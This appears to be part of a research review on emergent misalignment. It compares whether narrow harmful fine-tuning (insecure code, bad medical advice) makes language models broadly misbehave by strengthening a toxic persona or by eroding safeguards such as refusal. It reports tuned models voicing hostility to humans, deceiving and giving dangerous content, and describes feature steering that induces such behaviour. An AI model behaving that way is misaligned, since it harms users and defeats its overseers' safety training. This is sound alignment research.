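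The eight questions tracked the overall amount of misbehavior, with a rank correlation of 0.84, but were much worse at showing what kind it was. After training on insecure code, for instance, their average score was 0.00, but discrimination had shifted by 0.18.

Deception showed the largest disagreement in 63% of the pairs that differed by more than 0.20. It was also one of the misbehaviors on which the two AI judges agreed least with human labels. One judge's agreement with the labels was 0.44 and the other's was 0.36, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so judging errors may explain some of these differences.

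### Misbehavior and refusals can both rise

All eight entries in the EMERGE profile are misbehaviors, so the profile mainly records acquired behaviors. Lost good behavior has no entry of its own and shows up directly only in the separate measures of refusal, coherence and capability. On dangerous requests, a lost refusal can also appear as a gain in harmful answers, which is the wording problem that arises whenever a list includes "complies" but not "refuses".

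The average refusal rate fell by 2 to 6 percentage points in the Ministral, Llama and two older Qwen models. It rose in both Gemma-3 models, although misbehavior rose too.

| Measure | Gemma-3-12B: before | Gemma-3-12B: change | Gemma-3-4B: before | Gemma-3-4B: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility to humans | 0.1% | +24.1 points | 0.6% | +25.3 points |
| Abusive content | 0.2% | +17.3 | 0.5% | +16.1 |
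| Dangerous content | 8.6% | +7.8 | 10.1% | +9.6 |
| Deception | 40.1% | +35.3 | 40.7% | +34.5 |
| Refusals | – | +2.5 | – | +3.8 |
| Coherent answers | – | −14.2 | – | −16.7 |
| Capability | – | +1.3 | – | −5.9 |

With a cutoff of 5%, hostility to humans and abusive content count as acquired on average, because the start models almost never showed them. Dangerous content and deception don't, because the start models already showed both at rates above the cutoff.

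Every coherent answer to a dangerous request is a refusal, a safe answer or a harmful one. If refusals and harmful answers both become more common, safe answers must become rarer. Out of 100 answers, a hypothetical model might go from 40 refusals, 50 safe answers and 10 harmful ones to 44, 36 and 20. It has lost some of its ability or tendency to help safely, a good behavior that neither the misbehavior list nor the refusal rate measures.

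The published refusal figures are averages over different kinds of prompts, so the Gemma-3 models may have refused more factual questions and fewer dangerous requests. Refusal rates for each kind of prompt would settle this. But the two models' overall refusal rates didn't fall, so an overall decline in refusing can't explain why they misbehaved more.

### A tuned model that resembles its base model

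Giordani looked for erosion by comparing three versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B: the base model, the instruct model and an instruct model fine-tuned on insecure code. One test used a scripted answer in which an AI wishes it could kill humans who are dangerous to it. The instruct model gave this answer a low probability, while the base and fine-tuned models gave it similar, much higher probabilities. After the words "I wish I could", the instruct model favored continuations such as "help", while the other two spread their probability more widely, including to "control" and "erase".

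Giordani then measured the models' internal activity as they processed insecure code. Subtracting the base model's average activity from the instruct model's gives a direction that represents what instruction training changed. Along this direction, the tuned model was close to the instruct model in the early layers but moved back toward the base model in deeper layers.

The erosion account also has to explain why training on code affects a model's behavior on other subjects. Giordani compared how instruction training had changed the model's processing of insecure code and of toxic text. The largest change for toxic text closely resembled the second largest for insecure code. If one mechanism restrains both, code training that damages it would also affect conversation.

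The base model is the reference here, and the tuned model has moved closer to it. Two of the four kinds of change narrow a gap in this way: losing behaviors that the reference lacks and acquiring behaviors that it has. The tuned model may have lost the instruct model's refusals or acquired a tendency, shared by the base model, to voice violent wishes. The word probabilities can't show which happened because they always add up to 1, so any probability that "help" loses goes to other words.

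Measuring activity along a single direction ignores movement in every other direction. A model could go halfway back to the base model while moving somewhere that neither earlier model had been. Giordani also did not measure a model after harmless fine-tuning. Perhaps any training on code would push an instruct model back toward its base.

One of Giordani's tests compared the insecure-code dataset with a harmless one, which contained the same code but had the user request it for teaching or research. Training examples from the two datasets pushed the instruct model in unrelated or opposite directions. The model therefore distinguishes insecure code that someone requested from insecure code added without warning. This fits either account, since unrequested flaws could weaken a restraint or indicate a malicious author.

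### Harmless fine-tuning goes back just as far

Drake and Eberstadt (2026) make the missing comparison in *Transplanting, Inverting, and Preventing a Misalignment Persona*. They fine-tuned the base and instruct versions of Qwen2.5-32B on 6,000 examples of insecure code, and trained further copies on 6,000 examples of secure code. They used full fine-tuning, which updates every parameter, for some copies and LoRA, which makes much smaller updates, for others. Each tuned model then gave at least 800 answers to the usual eight questions.

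Drake and Eberstadt measured how each model's internal activity moved along two axes. The alignment axis runs from the base model's average activity to the instruct model's, so erosion is movement backward along it. The persona axis runs from the average activity on aligned answers to the average on misaligned ones, so strengthening the persona is movement forward along it. The two axes are almost at right angles, so a model can move along either one without moving along the other.

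The table shows the results for the instruct model. A cosine of 1 would mean all the movement was along the persona axis, and a cosine of 0 would mean none of it was. The rates for secure code are approximations calculated here from the published differences.

| Fine-tuning of the instruct model | Misaligned answers | Distance back toward the base model | Cosine with the persona axis |
|---|---|---|---|
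| LoRA, insecure code | 3.4% | 58.8 | +0.112 |
| LoRA, secure code | about 0.1% | 62.2 | +0.001 |
| Full, insecure code | 0.3% | 123.1 | −0.104 |
| Full, secure code | about 0.2% | 117.2 | −0.052 |

Fine-tuning on secure code moved the instruct model as far back toward the base model as fine-tuning on insecure code did, and full fine-tuning moved it about twice as far as LoRA did. But only LoRA on insecure code produced many misaligned answers, and only that combination moved the model forward along the persona axis. A general return toward the base model is therefore not enough to cause emergent misalignment.

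The distances and cosines in the table come from one training run of each type, but further runs gave similar results. Across five LoRA runs, insecure code moved the instruct model an average of 7.9 units along the persona axis, and secure code moved it 0.4. Full fine-tuning moved the instruct model slightly backward along the axis with both kinds of code, so the backward movement comes from the method rather than the data.

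All four models moved mostly along the alignment axis, with cosines between −0.75 and −0.80, which is 56% to 64% of the movement by squared length. For LoRA on insecure code, the persona axis accounts for about 1% (calculated here). This may be why Giordani found such a clear return toward the base model. The return is by far the larger effect, even when the smaller movement along the persona axis distinguishes the misaligned model.

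The base-model results are even stronger evidence against the erosion account, because a base model has had no instruction training to erode. After LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code, the base model still gave misaligned answers 1.8% of the time, 1.4 percentage points more than after fine-tuning on secure code. It also moved toward the instruct model along the alignment axis (cosine +0.238) while moving forward along the persona axis (+0.148). Emergent misalignment therefore doesn't require erosion in this sense either.

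An untouched base model gave 11 misaligned answers in 2,000, or 0.55%. After harmful fine-tuning, the instruct model's rate was about six times as high. If the fine-tuning had simply restored the base model's behavior, the two rates should have been close, so restoration alone doesn't explain the increase in this one behavior.

The erosion account can still be reasonably defended, because the alignment axis captures everything that instruction training changed, including tone and the habit of answering in a chat format. Drake and Eberstadt trained with plain text rather than the usual chat format, which could by itself push an instruct model back toward its base. Training on secure code and training on insecure code might therefore appear to erode the model equally on this axis, even if only insecure code weakened its safeguards. The experiment is strong evidence against a general return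 to the base model but only weak evidence against the loss of particular safeguards.

### Moving the persona into another model

The persona measurement is partly circular. Drake and Eberstadt defined the persona axis using LoRA models that insecure code had already made misaligned, so those models' high scores on it are unsurprising. To test whether the direction causes misbehavior, they added it to other models' internal activity.

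Transplanting the direction into a model trained on secure code raised its misaligned answers from 3 in 2,000 to 67, while a random direction of the same size produced 1. Over three further training runs, the transplanted direction produced an average of 2.8% misaligned answers, compared with about 1.1% for random directions. A fourth run had produced only one misaligned answer, too few to define a direction.

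Drake and Eberstadt write that pushing the base model along the persona direction mainly makes its answers incoherent, but their own transplant raised its misaligned answers from 11 to 71 out of 2,000. This inconsistency casts doubt on their explanation that a base model contains the persona but can't express it.

They also propose a reason why LoRA strengthens the persona and full fine-tuning doesn't. A small update has little capacity to build a separate skill for writing insecure code, so using an existing malicious character is an easier way to produce it. Consistent with this, misaligned answers fell from 10.4% with the smallest LoRA update to 1.3% with the largest. At the start of training, pushing the model toward the persona also made insecure code more likely. But this shortcut can't be the whole explanation, because the same push made secure code more likely too, with about 70%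 of the effect, yet training on secure code did not affect the persona axis.

By contrast, full fine-tuning on bad medical advice gave about 22% misaligned answers, so full fine-tuning does not always prevent misalignment. Removing that model's persona direction cut the rate from 21.4% to 9.8%, while removing a random direction left it near 22%. Removing the insecure-code persona direction from the medical model had no such effect, and the two directions overlapped only modestly, so there seem to be several related personas. Costa and Vicente found that insecure-code training made models' ratings less steady, which also fits poorly with a single, consistent villainous persona.

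Pushing a 7-billion-parameter model away from the persona during medical training raised the share of misaligned answers from 24% to 50%, the opposite of the intended effect. The increase occurred in all three training runs. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensated by strengthening the persona more.

All the main results come from the Qwen2.5 family, and they vary even within it. LoRA fine-tuning on insecure code caused little misalignment in the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models. The effect was borderline in Google's Gemma-2-27B. Wang and colleagues misaligned GPT-4o through full fine-tuning on insecure code, which had almost no effect on Qwen2.5-32B.

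### An axis with two ends

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports even larger effects in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Nadaf ran the same answers through the original instruct model twice, once with the speaker described as reckless and once as careful, and used the differences in internal activity to define a small set of persona directions. Blocking these directions throughout harmful fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to 0.0%, while blocking random directions had no effect. Adding the persona to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

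Blocking the directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data, so it may have stopped the harmful learning as a whole, not just its spread to other subjects. Nadaf's success may not contradict Drake and Eberstadt's failure to suppress the medical persona, because Nadaf blocked a set of directions while Drake and Eberstadt pushed against one, and the models differed in size.

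Neither study can fully separate loss from gain, because each defines the persona as a difference. Nadaf subtracts careful from reckless, and Drake and Eberstadt subtract aligned from misaligned. Any movement toward "reckless" is also movement away from "careful", so it could mean that a malicious character became stronger or that a careful one became weaker. The choice between "refuses" and "complies" creates the same ambiguity in the model's behavior that these differences create in its internals.

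### Misaligned personas without safety training

Wang and colleagues used a method that avoids this problem. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features for GPT-4o. Each feature has its own level of activity, so one can rise without another having to fall. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code or bad advice in eight fields, such as health and car maintenance, then looked for features that had become more active.

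Ten features had strong effects in both directions. Strengthening any of them made the original GPT-4o misbehave, and weakening them reduced misbehavior in the tuned models. The strongest, called the "toxic persona" feature, normally activates on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several others activate on sarcasm. Changes in the toxic persona feature alone separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one.

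The researchers also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. Before fine-tuning, it was not broadly misaligned. Its misalignment score was 7%, mostly because of a few narrow problems such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. Supervised fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the safety-trained version became after the same fine-tuning.

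This counts against the erosion account, because the absence of safety training did not produce broad misalignment and its presence did not noticeably change the effect of bad advice. However, this version of GPT-4o was not a base model. Its developers had still trained it to be a helpful assistant, so harmful fine-tuning could have eroded the effects of that training.

Reinforcement learning gave a different result. Wang and colleagues rewarded versions of the reasoning model o3-mini, with and without safety training, for bad answers, and the version without it became substantially more misaligned. They suggest that the starting model's behavior matters more in reinforcement learning, probably because a model that rarely attempts harmful answers produces fewer of them to reward. Safety training may therefore slow emergent misalignment even if the erosion of that training does not cause it.

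The reasoning of some rewarded models included references to a new persona, in one case a "bad boy persona", whereas the original o3-mini's reasoning often included statements that it was answering as ChatGPT. Taken literally, these references mean that the models gained a new persona and lost the old one.

Training a misaligned GPT-4o on secure code for 35 steps reduced its misalignment score to 0.1%, and 35 steps on correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. This fast recovery suggests that the harmful training had suppressed the model's good behavior without erasing it, although, as with other recovery tests, a control would make the evidence more convincing.

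### Stronger personas and weaker safeguards

Wang and colleagues ranked features by how much their activity had increased, so their search for causes could find only features that had become more active. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) looked for both increases and decreases. They fine-tuned four models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families on harmful medical, legal and security advice, and compared each with a copy trained on good advice in the same field. This comparison should largely cancel out the effects that any fine-tuning in that field would have.

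For each pair, they examined the 200 features whose activation had risen most and the 200 whose activation had fallen most. Most of these features had no obvious connection to alignment. Among the others, features for jailbreaks (attempts to talk a model out of its rules), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play had become more active, while features for refusal, crisis response, empathetic language and the model's identity as an assistant had become less active. The pattern appeared in all four models, but the researchers sorted the features by hand, using descriptions that were largely machine-written.

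The gains could cause misbehavior by themselves. Strengthening one jailbreak feature in Gemma 3 27B made 62% of its answers misaligned, compared with 35% after the most effective fine-tuning. Only about one in five of the features selected for testing had a clear effect, but random features had almost none.

The losses mattered too. Vetter and colleagues took models that harmful medical advice had misaligned and restored one suppressed feature in each.

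| Model | Restored feature | Misaligned answers before | Misaligned answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Claims to be an assistant | 22.9% | 1.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Warnings about safety and consent | 20.7% | 2.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | Polite expressions of uncertainty | 27.5% | 1.3% |

These are large effects, and the persona account alone would not lead us to look for them. They don't prove that losing these features caused the misalignment. Strengthening the assistant features enough might override a malicious persona even if fine-tuning had never changed those features. Weakening a persona feature worked about as well, reducing Gemma 2's misalignment rate to around 1%. The random-feature test that Vetter and colleagues describe covered only attempts to cause misalignment, so it can't show how many other features would have reduced it.

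Vetter and colleagues strengthened persona features in aligned models, but they don't report the obvious next experiment, weakening the safeguard features in those models. If losing the safeguards is enough to cause emergent misalignment, weakening them should produce broad misbehavior even with the persona features left unchanged.

### Weighing the accounts

The persona account has the better evidence. In four studies, strengthening persona directions or features caused misbehavior in models that had not undergone the harmful training. In Qwen2.5-32B, movement along the persona axis also separated the harmful LoRA models from the harmless ones, while a general return toward the base model did not.

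The broad erosion account, in which the model goes back to what it was before instruction training, looks wrong for the most closely tested cases. A narrower account is still plausible, in which harmful data weakens particular safeguards, such as refusal or the model's sense of being an assistant, while also strengthening a persona. Vetter and colleagues' results point toward this account. Both changes probably happen together in most cases, but no experiment has yet shown how much each contributes to the misalignment.

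There may be no unique way to divide the misbehavior between a persona and weakened safeguards. If the persona causes misbehavior only once the safeguards are weak, the two causes interact, and the share credited to each depends on which one the researcher changes first. The shares of a change in the gap depend on order in the same way.

### What counting losses and gains adds

A tester can check the erosion account's behavioral prediction by counting changes in behavior. The tester would profile the start model, the harmful fine-tune, a harmless fine-tune and the base model on the same prompts, using a list of behaviors that includes good conduct as well as misbehavior. With the base model as the reference, each change falls into one of the four types.

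| Change after harmful fine-tuning | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Loses a behavior that the base model lacks | Erosion, unless the harmless fine-tune loses it too |
| Acquires a behavior that the base model has | An old behavior may have returned, or a persona may have produced the same behavior |
| Loses a behavior that the base model has | Something other than a return to the base model |
| Acquires a behavior that the base model lacks | Something other than a return to the base model |

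If harmful fine-tuning mostly restores old behavior, nearly all the changes should be of the two types that narrow the gap with the base model. Many acquired behaviors that the base model lacks would be evidence against erosion. The tester should set aside changes that also appear in the harmless fine-tune.

This test should compare how often each model shows a behavior, as well as which behaviors it shows. In Drake and Eberstadt's experiment, the base model sometimes gave misaligned answers, so a test with a low enough cutoff would count misalignment as an old behavior that had returned, even though the tuned model gave such answers much more often. Base models are also hard to test, because they may continue a question instead of answering it, and a behavior may seem absent only because the prompt didn't elicit it. Some prompts should resemble the training data, since misbehavior can persist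 on those prompts after it has disappeared from ordinary conversation.

The count would also describe the damage more fully than a list of misbehaviors does, because it would include the safe answers that the Gemma-3 models may have lost.

What the count can't identify is the mechanism, and that matters for repair. A developer who sees acquired misbehavior and tries to train the persona away could make it worse, as happened with bad medical advice. Deciding between the causes takes an intervention in the start model, before any harmful training:

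1. Weaken the safeguard features and leave the persona features alone.
2. Strengthen the persona features and leave the safeguard features alone.
3. Do both.
4. Change random features by the same amounts, as a control.

The size of each change should match how much harmful fine-tuning changed that feature. Researchers often steer a feature as hard as they can without making the answers incoherent, which shows the effects the feature can have but not the effects it had during fine-tuning. If weakening the safeguards reproduces most of the tuned model's profile, the acquired behaviors result mainly from a loss. If strengthening the persona reproduces it, they result mainly from a gain. If only the combination does, both changes were necessary.
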